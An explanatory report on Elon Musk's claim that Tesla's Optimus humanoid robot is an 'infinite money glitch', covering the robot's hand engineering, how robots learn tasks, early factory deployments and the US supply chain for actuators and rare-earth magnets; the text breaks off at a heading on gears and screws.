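# Musk's claim that Tesla Optimus is an "infinite money glitch", and what building humanoid robots in the United States would take

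## What did Musk say about Optimus and money?

Optimus is a humanoid robot that Tesla, the American electric car maker, is developing. Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, usually with two legs, two arms and hands, so that they can work in places built for people. Tesla showed a first prototype in 2022. Elon Musk, who runs the company, hoped to make the robot in high volumes, possibly in the millions, and guessed it would cost less than $20,000, according to Fortune (2022). He thought people could probably buy one "within three to five years". He now aims to deliver robots to customers in late 2027, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. That is at the end of the range he gave in 2022, or slightly past it.

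Readers need two engineering terms to follow what Musk says about Optimus. An actuator is the unit that moves a joint. It consists of a motor, a gear or screw that turns the motor's fast spin into slow, forceful movement, and the electronics that control them. Degrees of freedom are the independent ways in which a hand, an arm or a whole robot can move. A door has one, because it only swings on its hinges, and a human shoulder has three. Extra degrees of freedom make a robot more dexterous, but they usually require more actuators, and the software has to control more movements at once.

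On 5 February 2026, two podcasts published a long interview in which Musk called Optimus "the infinite money glitch". The interviewers were Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe and host of Cheeky Pint. The transcript in Patel's *Elon Musk* and Cheeky Pint's description of the episode both use the word "glitch", not "machine".

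### The exchange

About an hour into the conversation, the three men were discussing a plan by xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company, for software that can do whatever a person at a computer can do. Musk said he would be surprised if nobody had solved that by the end of 2026. He argued that without a body, AI can move electrons and make people more productive, but can at most be a very good remote worker. Physical robots, he said, give "essentially" unlimited capability. He then said, "I call Optimus the infinite money glitch."

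Collison, rather than Musk, explained why: "Because you can use them to make more Optimuses." Musk answered "Yeah" and then described three things he said were growing exponentially: digital intelligence, the capability of AI chips, and electromechanical dexterity, meaning how well the robot's body can move and handle things. He said a robot's usefulness is roughly the three multiplied together. He added that "the robot can start making the robots", and called the result "a supernova".

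Musk conflated two quantities in this answer. The three exponentials concern how much one robot can do, while robots making robots concerns how many there are. Better chips, for example, make a robot more capable but don't increase the number of robots. The total work robots perform is the product of the two quantities, so growth in either would raise it, but the evidence for each is of a different kind.

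Collison then objected that if some input other than labour sets the limit on production, "it's not quite an infinite money glitch". Economics textbooks commonly list four inputs to production: land, labour, capital and enterprise. Robots would make labour plentiful, but they would not create land, and a factory with enough workers can still run short of copper.

Musk conceded the word "infinite" ("So no, not infinite"), but said the economy could still grow by "many, many orders of magnitude", an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. He suggested a million times its present size. He then estimated that harnessing a millionth of the Sun's energy would mean an economy about 100,000 times as large as today's, give or take a factor of ten. Earlier in the same interview he had used the figure of 100,000 for electricity, so his estimate assumes that the economy grows in proportion to the energy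 it uses. He had also talked about harnessing a millionth of the Sun's energy in a January interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, but there he was speaking only of energy. He did not directly answer Collison's examples of land and copper, or estimate how many robots such an economy would need or how long they would take to build it.

### Where the phrase comes from

Players of video games use "infinite money glitch" for a fault in a game's rules or code that lets them collect money repeatedly with almost no effort. The earliest online use listed in Know Your Meme's *Infinite Money Glitch* is from a December 2002 player's guide to the 1997 game *Castlevania: Symphony of the Night*. The player cast a certain spell while talking to a shopkeeper, which opened a menu that should have stayed shut, and used that menu to equip the last jewel of its kind before selling it. This left the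 player with 255 of that jewel, the maximum that a single byte of computer memory can hold.

The phrase passed into general slang in the early 2020s as a name for any scheme that seems to produce money from nothing. Know Your Meme adds that such schemes often involve fraud, take more labour than their promoters admit, or run into a limit. One such scheme appeared two weeks before the Musk interview. The American retailer GameStop sold the Nintendo Switch 2 console for $415, and a promotion raised its trade-in value to $472 for anyone who also bought a used game. A customer could therefore buy the console, trade it in while buying a used game, and repeat the process with more store credit than the console had cost. Kotaku (2026) suspected a marketing stunt but thought the loop was probably real, and reported that GameStop changed the terms after a YouTuber filmed himself using it.

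In both cases the money comes from a loop in which each round returns more than it took to start, and the surplus pays for the next round. The loop also depends on a price or rule that has not yet been corrected. Collison's explanation fits the loop well, because a robot builds a robot and then there are two to build more. The comparison fits less well on the second point, because market prices do tend to adjust.

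### Two claims under one phrase

Musk had used the phrase before, for a different reason. On Tesla's call with investors on 22 October 2025, Barclays analyst Dan Levy asked about the limits of the company's competence. Musk said in his reply that "Optimus at scale is the infinite money glitch", according to The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He argued that one robot would probably do five times as much in a year as a person, since it can work around the clock and does not even have to stop to charge if it stays plugged in. He did not mention robots building robots in that answer.

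Musk gave a third version in November 2025, at the meeting where Tesla shareholders approved a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion. According to Molla's *The wildest stuff Elon Musk said at Tesla’s shareholder meeting*, he said that AI and robotics could enlarge the world economy by a factor of 10 or perhaps 100, and that Optimus was "kind of like" an infinite money glitch. Three months later, he put the factor at 100,000 or a million.

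The size of the economy is a result, though, and only two of these statements give a mechanism that could produce it.

One reading is that each robot does work worth more than the robot costs, and Tesla earns money by selling or renting out a great many of them. The robots' output doesn't compound by itself. If each robot does the work of five people, a thousand robots do the work of five thousand this year and next, unless somebody pays for more robots.

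The other is self-replication, in which machines make more machines of their own kind. If a thousand robots could build another thousand in some period, and the total kept doubling at that rate, there would be just over a million robots after ten periods.

Either claim could be true without the other. A robot could earn its owner a good return while people and conventional machines build every copy of it, as they now build lorries and industrial robot arms. Robots could also assemble one another, but so slowly or wastefully that human workers would do the work for less. People who argue about the phrase can misunderstand each other partly because it can refer to either claim. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, read the phrase as a business plan to make virtual humans and robots, and then turn the glitch on.

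Musk has put forward both a weaker and a stronger form of self-replication. In the interview he mostly meant the weaker one, in which robots take over some of the labour in Tesla's factories. He said, "as Optimus robots build Optimus robots, the cost will drop very quickly." But when Patel asked what share of the human work in one of Tesla's large factories the upcoming Optimus 3 could do, Musk said he was not sure and guessed 10 to 20 percent, maybe more. On that estimate, people would still do most of the work of building the next robot, and the metals, magnets and chips would come from elsewhere.

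Musk made a stronger form of the claim on X, his social network, two days before the interview came out. A user asked whether the plans of his rocket company, SpaceX, were how "von Neumann probes" begin. Musk said yes, and added that Optimus would become the first "von Neumann machine", able to found a civilization by itself on any planet that allowed it. *Elon Musk Says Tesla's Optimus Can Build Civilization On Any Planet* (Shaikh, 2026) explains that the term comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and means a machine that copies itself from raw materials it finds. Such a machine would have to mine ore, refine it and make its own chips, as well as assemble parts.

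In another post, which Webull quotes, Musk wrote that about a million Optimus robots and roughly a gigawatt of solar power would form the first system able to replicate itself entirely from local materials. That is about one kilowatt per robot. This is more plausible than a single robot building a copy of itself, since no single worker, human or robot, can make a microchip from sand. It also means that the strong form of the glitch would start only once about a million robots were already at work.

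### The three hard things

When Patel asked how the United States could build humanoid robots at the volumes and prices China is heading for, Musk replied that there were "really only three hard things": real-world intelligence, the hand, and manufacturing at scale. He had named the same three on the October 2025 investor call as things other robot makers lack.

Musk used "real-world intelligence" to mean software that turns camera images into movements. He compared it with Tesla's driving software, which reduces about 1.5 gigabytes of video a second to about 2 kilobytes of commands. Patel objected that a car has few controls while a robot has dozens of degrees of freedom. He added that Tesla learned from millions of cars that customers were already driving, whereas nobody will buy robots that do not yet work. Musk conceded the point and proposed an "Optimus Academy", in which at least 10,000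 robots would practise tasks while millions of simulated robots did the same. In October 2026 he told investors that Tesla still had to build between 10,000 and 20,000 robots for this purpose, according to *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tesla therefore has to pay for thousands of robots used mainly to produce training data before it has one that can earn back its cost.

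Musk said the hand is harder than all the rest of the robot's electromechanical parts combined. In October 2025 he had explained that this is partly because most of the muscles that work a human hand sit in the forearm. Optimus copies that arrangement, so the difficulty extends to the forearm. He had also come to think that each difference in length and strength between the fingers serves a purpose. In February 2026 he said that Optimus already had a hand with all the degrees of freedom of a human one. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the hand is durable, and eight months later the hand was still among the problems holding up deliveries.

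Musk said the obstacle to manufacturing is that Tesla cannot order the parts. The company designed the actuators from scratch, including their motors, gears, electronics and sensors, and "there is no supply chain for this". He still thought Optimus 3 was the right version to make at about a million a year, with another version to come before ten million. He had told investors in 2025 that a few hundred robots would not be relevant. By September 2026 Tesla was building several hundred a week. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) lists problems that closely match Musk's own list: hands that break, suppliers that cannot keep up, and software that cannot apply what it has learned to new situations.

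### What has to be true

Musk tied a national argument to the financial one. China has four times as many people as the United States, he said, and in his view a harder-working population, so America "can't win with just humans" and needs robots to close the gap. The claim about valuable labour, together with this argument about China, holds only if:

1. Optimus can do a factory worker's job at a useful speed, with few enough errors and stoppages that nobody has to stand beside it.
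2. Tesla can build something like a million of the robots a year in the United States, although the suppliers for most of the parts do not yet exist.
3. Robot labour can make up for China's larger workforce and for its lead in refining and components.
4. Tesla carries out its plan, and does so before its competitors carry out theirs.
5. One robot earns more than it costs to build, power and repair, and Tesla keeps a good part of the difference once rivals start to cut their prices.

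Self-replication, and the enormous economy that Musk expects from it, would require two further things:

6. Robots can do enough of the work of making robots, from the parts up, for their number to grow quickly through their own labour.
7. Land, metals and energy do not run short long before the economy has grown a thousandfold, let alone a millionfold.

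## Can a humanoid robot do a factory worker's job?

Humanoid robots can do parts of some factory jobs, but in late 2026 Optimus cannot do a whole one unattended. Lambert reported in September 2026, relaying The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, that the robots in Tesla's own factories stay in tightly controlled, supervised areas and run programs written for specific tasks. Tesla does not yet have a robot hand that lasts for decades, as a human worker's does, or software that learns a simple new task in minutes, as a worker can.

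### Why the hand is so hard

An international patent filing published in April 2026 describes the design of the current hand. The hand has 22 degrees of freedom, twice as many as the previous version, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robot Hand Patent Reveals the Clever Engineering Inside Optimus’s Fingers* (2026). A human hand is usually said to have 27, the figure TeslaMagz uses for comparison, but six of those are for the movement of the wrist. That leaves 21 for the fingers and thumb, with four for each finger and five for the thumb. Tesla's hand therefore has about as many movements as a human one, but the count doesn't show how strong, precise or durable those movements are.

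Motors strong enough to grip a tool do not fit inside a finger. Tesla puts them in the forearm, 25 to each arm according to TeslaMagz, and runs cables from them through the wrist into the fingers, like the tendons in a human arm. This also keeps weight away from the end of the arm. Moving a motor from the hand to a point half as far from the shoulder halves the torque the shoulder needs to hold that motor up, and cuts the torque needed to swing it just as quickly by three quarters.

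The layout is not new. NASA's *Advanced Humanoid Robotic Hand Technologies* describes tendon-driven fingers with force and touch sensing on the agency's R2 robot, which went to the International Space Station in 2011. *CRAFT* (Lin, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a research hand that can hold chopsticks, with actuators in the forearm, hard finger bones and soft joints that give way on contact. Tesla's challenge is to make millions of such hands that can survive factory work.

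A cable can pull but not push, so controlling four joints independently takes at least five cables. Each finger on Tesla's robot hand has four degrees of freedom but only three cables, according to Teslarati. Some joints must therefore move together or rely on springs to return, so the software commands fewer separate movements than the hand's 22 degrees of freedom. Human fingers have a similar limitation, since most people cannot bend the last joint of a finger without bending the middle one.

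Bending the wrist can also move the fingers, even when no motor has turned, because any cable that runs to one side of the wrist's hinge has to lengthen or shorten. A cable 10 millimetres from the hinge's axis shifts by about 10 millimetres when the wrist bends 60 degrees, which is enough to curl a finger. A cable that passes through the axis avoids the problem, but a wrist has two hinges at right angles to each other. The newsletter Droids explains that in Tesla's design the cables leave the forearm side by side and then regroup one above another inside the wrist. That would let the bundle line up with each hinge in turn.

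Friction makes it hard to tell how firmly the hand is gripping. Where a cable slides around bends, the pull at the motor and the pull at the finger are related by

motor pull = finger pull × e^(μφ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction and φ is the total angle of the bends in radians. With μ at 0.1 and bends that add up to 180 degrees, the motor has to pull 37 percent harder than the force that reaches the finger. When the cable slides back the other way, the error reverses. Software that judged grip from the motor's effort alone could therefore be wrong by roughly a third in either direction, and a thin plastic clip may not tolerate that.

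Touch sensors in the fingertips would solve this problem, but fingertips are where a hand wears most. An earlier version of the hand had a soft covering that preserved touch sensing, and Tesla said then that it still had to finish integrating the sensors and lighten the forearm, according to The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors*. Tesla is now developing a "sensing glove" that staff can swap quickly, instead of relying on sensors built into the hand, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*. Musk told investors in October that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear, and that a robot's skin doesn't heal. With a glove, staff can replace the skin when it wears out.

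Heat limits how long the hand can grip. An electric motor's torque grows in proportion to the current, but the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current, so gripping twice as hard produces four times the heat. The motor keeps drawing current even while the hand holds a heavy part motionless. Designers can add a screw that locks under load, but the finger then yields less when it bumps into something. Musk told Patel that Optimus has to carry heavy objects for long periods without overheating, and gave this as one reason it will cost more than small Chinese humanoids.

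The robot also has to last. A robot that grips something every 30 seconds for 20 hours a day makes 2,400 grips a day and 876,000 a year. Lambert reported that on a call in October, Musk listed making sure the robot does not wear out after a month of use among the problems to solve. A month at 20 hours a day is 600 hours, which a person on a 40-hour week works in 15 weeks. An Optimus engineer on the same call also named custom gears as a reliability concern. Tesla wants to start with jobs that are repetitive or run around the clock, which wear out a hand fastest.

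### How a robot learns a task

Optimus's software, like that of Tesla's cars, turns camera images into motor commands. Musk told Patel that the cars take in video 36 times a second and issue commands 18 times a second. Handling objects requires some faster reactions, because an object that slips from a robot's fingers falls 1.5 centimetres in an eighteenth of a second. Robot designers therefore usually run simple, fast control loops in the joints and use a slower neural network to decide where the hand should go. Musk also wants xAI's model Grok to act as a higher layer that assigns tasks to many robots, for instance when they build a factory.

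Engineers train the network largely on examples. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a task while the system records camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains how the network learns from these recordings. Given one moment of a recording, the network predicts the next action, for example as a set of joint angles. Training then adjusts the network to shrink the difference between its prediction and what the person did. Researchers call this behavioural cloning.

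Its main weakness is that errors accumulate. A robot that reaches two centimetres too far to the left sees a scene that none of its demonstrations contained, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Even without that effect, small failure rates add up over many steps. If a job has 50 steps and the robot gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it completes the job only 61 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it completes the job 95 percent of the time. A robot that performs well in a short video may therefore still stop a production line several times a shift.

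Teleoperation is also expensive. Every hour of it requires a robot and a person, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. According to The Robot Report, operators cannot feel what the robot is touching or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to do the same. A teleoperation station costs $40,000 to $60,000, while the parts for one wearable rig that records a person's own movements cost about $600, according to *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*.

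That difference in price helps to explain why robot companies want to learn from people directly. In July 2026, Tesla said Optimus would be the first humanoid robot to learn to work by watching, without being programmed, according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026). At the Fremont plant in California, trainers have worn helmets with cameras to record tasks, according to a Business Insider report that Stanciuc relayed. Some employees refuse to record training data for a robot intended to replace human work in Tesla's factories, according to Qué!'s *Tesla pide a sus trabajadores que enseñen a trabajar a Optimus* (2026). Video also doesn't record how hard a hand squeezes, and the software has to translate the movements of a human hand into those of a robot hand with different proportions and limits.

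Robots can also learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning, in which software tries an action, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score better. Real robots are slow at this and break, so developers usually start in simulation. According to Understanding AI, the American humanoid maker Figure taught its Figure 02 robot to walk this way. A virtual copy made millions of attempts, and a physical robot could walk once Figure installed the resulting model. Figure said a few hours of computing produced years of simulated experience.

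Hands are harder to simulate than legs. Feet mostly touch firm ground, but hands have to handle cloth, loose wiring and oily steel, and a small error in the simulated friction or softness can determine whether a grip holds. Researchers call the mismatch between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap. They reduce it by randomly varying the weights, friction and delays in the simulator, so that the software cannot rely on any one set of values, and by correcting the simulator with measurements from real robots.

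### The data gap and the Optimus Academy

All of these methods need data from the physical world, and Tesla has far less of it for robots than for cars. When Patel raised this, Musk pointed to the Optimus Academy, where robots would generate data through practice that he calls self-play. He said the academy might grow to 20,000 or 30,000 robots, and that their practice would also help close the sim-to-real gap.

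The two fleets can be compared with simple assumptions. Suppose that the Academy has 20,000 robots that work 20 hours a day, and that people drive 10 million Teslas for an hour a day:

- Robots: 20,000 × 20 hours × 365 days = 146 million hours a year
- Cars: 10 million × 1 hour × 365 days = 3.65 billion hours a year

The cars produce 25 times as many hours as the robots. With 30,000 robots the ratio falls to about 17, and with 10,000 it rises to 50. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026) reports that Tesla has delivered ten million cars in its whole history. Some of those are no longer on the road, so using ten million slightly overstates the cars' hours.

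Hours are a crude measure, though. Most driving is uneventful, so a large share of the cars' hours is of little use for training. Tesla can give an Academy robot a task that it does badly, have it try a hundred times and record which attempts failed. But the car owners paid for their cars and mostly drove them competently, which gave Tesla good demonstrations at little cost. Tesla has to build, power and repair every Academy robot itself, and a robot that learns by trial and error spends many of its early hours failing. Optimus also has more to learn than a car does, since its two hands alone have 44 degrees of freedom.

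The Academy would still produce far more data than Tesla has now. Tangermann puts the existing data at hundreds of thousands of hours, and 20,000 robots would add 400,000 hours in one day.

In July 2026 Tesla said that the first robots from its new production line would go to the Academy to collect training data, according to 每经网's *特斯拉Optimus最新进展* (2026). Most of the several hundred robots it now builds each week go to testing, training and data collection. Building 20,000 robots would take 40 weeks at 500 a week, or 20 weeks at the 1,000 a week that Tesla's managers want to reach by the end of the year. Both estimates assume that the robots last. If every hand wore out in a month, an Academy with 20,000 robots would need 40,000 replacement hands a month.

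People still do much of the teaching. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software team, said in October that the robots would learn first by watching humans and then through self-play. The same month, Tesla advertised for staff to run Optimus data collection at Fremont, including a night-shift supervisor, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Optimus招数据岗确认* (2026).

### What humanoids have done at work

Demonstrations are poor evidence of what a robot can do alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that an Optimus handing out water bottles at a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025 raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. The gesture resembled a remote operator taking off a headset, which added to doubts about how autonomous the robots are. Paid work is a better test, although most of the published figures come from the robots' makers, who choose what to release.

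In November 2025 Figure published one of the more detailed accounts, covering eleven months at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its Figure 02 robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them in a fixture for conventional robots to weld. Figure reported more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded, for over 30,000 cars. It measured the robot against three targets: taking no more than 37 seconds of each 84-second cycle to load the parts, placing more than 99 percent of them correctly, and needing no human intervention during a shift.

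Those hours amount to 125 ten-hour shifts, or about half a year of weekdays for one robot. At the average rate of 72 parts an hour, 99 percent accuracy would leave about seven misplaced parts in every ten-hour shift, each of which could hold up the welding. Figure also said that the forearm failed more often than any other part of the hardware, because it had to fit joints, wiring and cooling into a space the size of a human forearm. Tesla also puts the motors that drive Optimus's hands in the forearm.

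Agility Robotics, another American company, has put its Digit robot to work in a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, where it lifts plastic totes onto a conveyor. Agility announced in November 2025 that the robots there had moved more than 100,000 totes since mid-2024, or about 200 per calendar day. A person who moved one every 15 seconds would move 200 in under an hour. The average shows how little of the warehouse's work the robots had taken on, though it understates Digit's working speed because it includes idle days and the start-up period.

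Michael Tam, chief brand officer of the Chinese robot maker UBTech, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the company's Walker S2 robots were 30 to 50 percent as productive as human workers, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. UBTech was aiming for 80 percent by 2027. Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, announced the same month that its Atlas humanoids would start work at its Georgia car plant in 2028. They are to start by putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them, and to move on to assembly work around 2030.

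Musk estimates that one Optimus would do five times as much work in a year as a person. A year has 8,760 hours, almost five times the 1,800 or so that a full-time employee works, so his estimate assumes a robot that works at human speed and never stops. If the robot never stopped but worked at 30 to 50 percent of human speed, as UBTech's figures suggest, it would replace about one and a half to two and a half people. A factory would then have to subtract the time people spend supervising, resetting and repairing it.

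These jobs also suit a robot because the parts arrive in known places, the movements repeat, and the building is laid out in advance. Such jobs could make up the 10 to 20 percent of human work in a Tesla factory that Musk guesses Optimus 3 could do. The rest of the work includes threading cables through a car body, noticing that a part is wrong, and moving to another station when a colleague is ill.

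### Can robots learn unfamiliar work?

A robot that needs months of engineering for each task is not much different from the industrial arms that factories already have. According to Tangermann, Optimus still takes days to learn basic tasks. Researchers elsewhere have made clear progress in robot learning. Physical Intelligence, an American company that writes software for many kinds of robot, reported in April 2025 that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. In November 2025 it reported that practice on real robots, with reinforcement learning, had more than doubled their output on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and roughly halved their failures.

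The company's founders told Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, that intelligence is the bottleneck in robotics and that they built the company around that idea. Their robots use plain two-fingered grippers, and their results suggest that good software can make simple hardware much more capable. If such grippers are enough for many factory tasks, Tesla may be solving a harder problem than its first customers require. But the results provide little evidence about whether software can control a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or whether such a hand will last.

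The EgoScale project at the chip maker NVIDIA bears more directly on Optimus. *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot* describes how the project began with 20,854 hours of video of people using their hands, and converted the wrist and finger movements into a common format with 22 degrees of freedom. The researchers then trained the model on a small set of matched recordings of people and robots. They found that each doubling of the video reduced the error by the same amount. Going from 20,854 hours to the 146 million that the Academy could record in a year would take about 13 more doublings, each bringing the same improvement if the pattern held. That is a reason to expect progress from more data, though each doubling would take twice as much additional video as the one before.

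### The dispute over dexterity

Experts disagree widely about when humanoid robots will be useful. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, which sells chips to robot companies, said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were a few years away. Six months later Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, said the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, Scientific American reported.

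Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had the right data and had learned over decades how to prepare it. Nobody has done this for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people depend on them more than they realise. In an experiment he cites, a person took about four times as long to pick up and light a match when their fingertips were numbed. He thinks companies that train robots on video of people at work are leaving out the information that makes human hands dexterous, and that more video won't supply it.

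One reply is that a remote operator who gets no touch feedback can already make a robot fold a shirt or pour water. If a person can do a task using only the robot's cameras, the cameras must supply enough information for it, and software could in principle learn to do it too. Brooks's example partly supports this, since the person with numb fingers did light the match, but it took four times as long. This suggests that a robot without touch may also be slower, and a slowdown of that size would matter to a factory that pays for output.

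The other reply is to add touch sensing, as NASA did and as Tesla is trying to do with its glove. That strengthens Brooks's point about data, because video from helmet cameras doesn't record pressure or slip. Tesla would have to collect those measurements with robots or with instrumented gloves on people. The Academy could collect them, since a robot with working sensors would record pressure and slip every time it gripped something. Results so far support Brooks's view that robots need better data, but they also support his opponents' claim that robots can learn useful manipulation without touch. They don't show whether a robot can do fine assembly at human speed.

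Brooks also worries about falls, and advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. A humanoid that needs that much space cannot replace one worker in a row of people. Factories can put robots behind barriers or in separate areas, but then they have to rearrange the work around the robot, and much of the reason for giving it a human shape was to avoid that.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Ambi Robotics, objects that robots lack training data on the scale that large language models had. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, compares the data available to robots with the text used to train those models, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read. At 200 words a minute without a break, ten trillion words would take 95,000 years. In an interview, Goldberg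 and Euchner (2026), in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, say good data are scarcest for manipulation and dexterity.

Researchers who expect faster progress answer that a robot does not have to learn everything from robot data. Rhoda AI, a start-up that first trains its models on internet video, says it has cut the robot-specific training for a task from more than 10,000 hours to between 8 and 10, according to Koetsier's *Rhoda AI*. Simulation adds experience too, at least for walking. A company with Tesla's resources could also close the gap, large as it is. One hundred thousand years is 877 million hours, which an Academy of 20,000 robots would record in six years. An hour of robot practice and an hour of reading don't teach the same amount, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

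Goldberg thinks robotics can advance without waiting for this. He proposes that companies use conventional engineering to make robots good enough for one narrow job, sell them, and gather data from them as they work. Goldberg says Ambi Robotics has collected 200,000 hours of data this way, from machines that have sorted 100 million packages. Its customers pay for the robots that produce the data, whereas Tesla has to pay for the Academy itself.

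## What would it take to build a million humanoid robots a year in the United States?

To build a million humanoid robots a year from American-made parts, the United States would need far more factories for magnets, precision gears and roller screws than it has now. Assembly is a smaller obstacle. Owens (2026) reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla has installed most of a line there that could assemble a million robots a year. However, the line can only run as fast as parts arrive. Musk told Patel that for Optimus "there's nothing you can pick out of a catalog, at any price". The only possible exception he mentioned was capacitors, which store electric charge.

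### Why production starts slowly

The output of a new production line usually follows an S-curve. Musk described an agonizingly slow start, then exponential growth, then steady growth, and finally a levelling off. At first the line stops whenever a machine jams or a part doesn't fit, and engineers can find many of these faults only by running it. Each fault they fix lets the line make more robots, so they find the next faults sooner. Later, when few faults remain, the slowest machine limits output.

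The logistic function is a common way to describe such a curve:

weekly output = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here C is the line's capacity, t is the time in weeks, m is the week in which output reaches half of capacity, and k sets the steepness. If a line with a capacity of 20,000 robots a week started at 500 a week and took a year to reach 19,000, its output would have to double about every five and a half weeks at first, and it would make about 470,000 robots that year. If the same climb took two years, the line would make only about 160,000 robots in the first year, about a third as many.

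Musk expects Optimus production to increase slowly. Tesla (2026) told investors in July that the difficulty of increasing production is proportional to how new the parts are, and that Optimus would be its hardest product yet to scale. For its cars, Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from established suppliers. Suppose a robot has 100 custom components, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being ready on time. The chance that all of them are ready is then 0.6 percent, compared with 60 percent for a robot with ten custom components.

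Musk wants Tesla to build ten million Optimus 4 robots a year, a figure he called an aspiration. He told investors that Tesla would build them in Austin, Texas, and make more of the parts itself, probably including much of the circuit-board work. A redesign could replace parts that take too long to machine with ones that factories can mould or stamp. But production of each new part would start slowly, so the redesign would also bring back some of the early problems.

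### One robot every 32 seconds

To make a million robots a year, a factory that never stopped would have to finish one every 32 seconds, or every 15 seconds if it ran only two eight-hour shifts on weekdays. A million a year is about 19,200 a week, which Musk rounds up to 20,000.

Each robot would spend much longer than 32 seconds on the line, because many stations work on different robots at the same time. A job that takes longer than that needs several stations side by side. If every robot had to pass a ten-minute strength test, the factory would need 19 test stands.

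Tesla already works at a comparable pace. It delivered 486,500 cars in the third quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026), or one every 16 seconds across all its factories. The parts would therefore be newer to Tesla than the speed of assembly. Musk says one Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so a million robots would need ten billion parts a year, or 317 a second. If one part in a million were faulty, about one robot in a hundred would have a faulty part.

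The scarcest part sets the pace:

robots per year = the smallest value of (yearly supply of a part ÷ number of that part in each robot)

Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, so a million robots would need 78 million actuators. If Tesla could get only ten million hand actuators, it could build only 200,000 complete robots, no matter how many other parts it had.

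Suppliers have little reason to prepare for such numbers yet. According to McKinsey, suppliers won't build dedicated production lines while orders are small, and orders stay small while the parts are expensive. Most robot makers can't promise to buy large volumes over several years. Tesla has more money than most of them and can make some parts itself, but then it has to pay for all the machinery. A supplier that buys machines to make parts for Optimus 3 also risks that Optimus 4 won't use those parts.

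### Motors and magnets

McKinsey estimates that actuators account for 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. In an actuator's motor, current in fixed coils creates a rotating magnetic field, which turns the permanent magnets on the moving part. Factories already make such motors in large numbers for electric cars and industrial machines, so McKinsey rates the risk of a shortage as low. Tesla designs its own "frameless" motors, which have no housing so that engineers can build them directly into a joint.

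The magnets are harder to obtain. The motors need strong magnets to produce enough torque in a small space, usually made from an alloy of iron, boron and neodymium, a rare-earth metal. China has about 69 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 percent of its magnet processing and refining, according to McKinsey. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* attributes 90 percent of the permanent magnets used in motors to China, and 3 percent each to Japan and the United States.

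Planned American factories could make enough magnets for a million robots a year. If each robot used two kilograms of magnets, a million would need 2,000 tonnes. MP Materials, which runs the rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass in California, designed its first magnet plant, in Fort Worth, Texas, to make about 1,000 tonnes a year. In July 2025 it agreed with the US Defense Department to build a second plant, planned to start up in 2028, which would help raise its total capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. The robots would use a fifth of that. But makers of cars, weapons and electronics want the same magnets, and MP Materials has already promised part of its output to General Motors and Apple.

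Musk told investors in April 2025 that China's export controls had affected Optimus. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the Chinese government had begun to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain some of them. Musk said that Tesla was seeking a licence and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use.

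China announced wider controls in October 2025, then suspended them until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with the United States. The April licensing rules stayed in force, although China began granting general licences that cover repeated shipments to the same customer. Tesla could therefore buy Chinese magnets only with the Chinese government's permission.

Morgan Stanley thinks China can use rare earths to "dial the output of the Western manufacturing complex", according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley*. The bank also warned that new capacity could take up to 20 years to build. Twenty years is plausible for a mine but too long for a magnet plant. MP Materials broke ground in Fort Worth in 2022 and began trial production of magnets there in early 2025.

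Tesla could reduce its dependence on these licences by using magnets without dysprosium or terbium. The April rules cover neodymium magnets that contain these elements, which manufacturers add so that the magnets keep their strength when hot. A motor that stays cool doesn't need either element. Avoiding them is difficult in Optimus because its hand motors heat up whenever the robot holds something heavy.

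Another option is ferrite, a cheap magnetic material without rare earths. Ferrite magnets store roughly a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets of the same volume, so the motors have to be larger. Tesla said in 2023 that its next car motor would use no rare earths, but a car has more room for a larger motor than a robot forearm that already holds 25 small ones.

### Gears, screws and bearings

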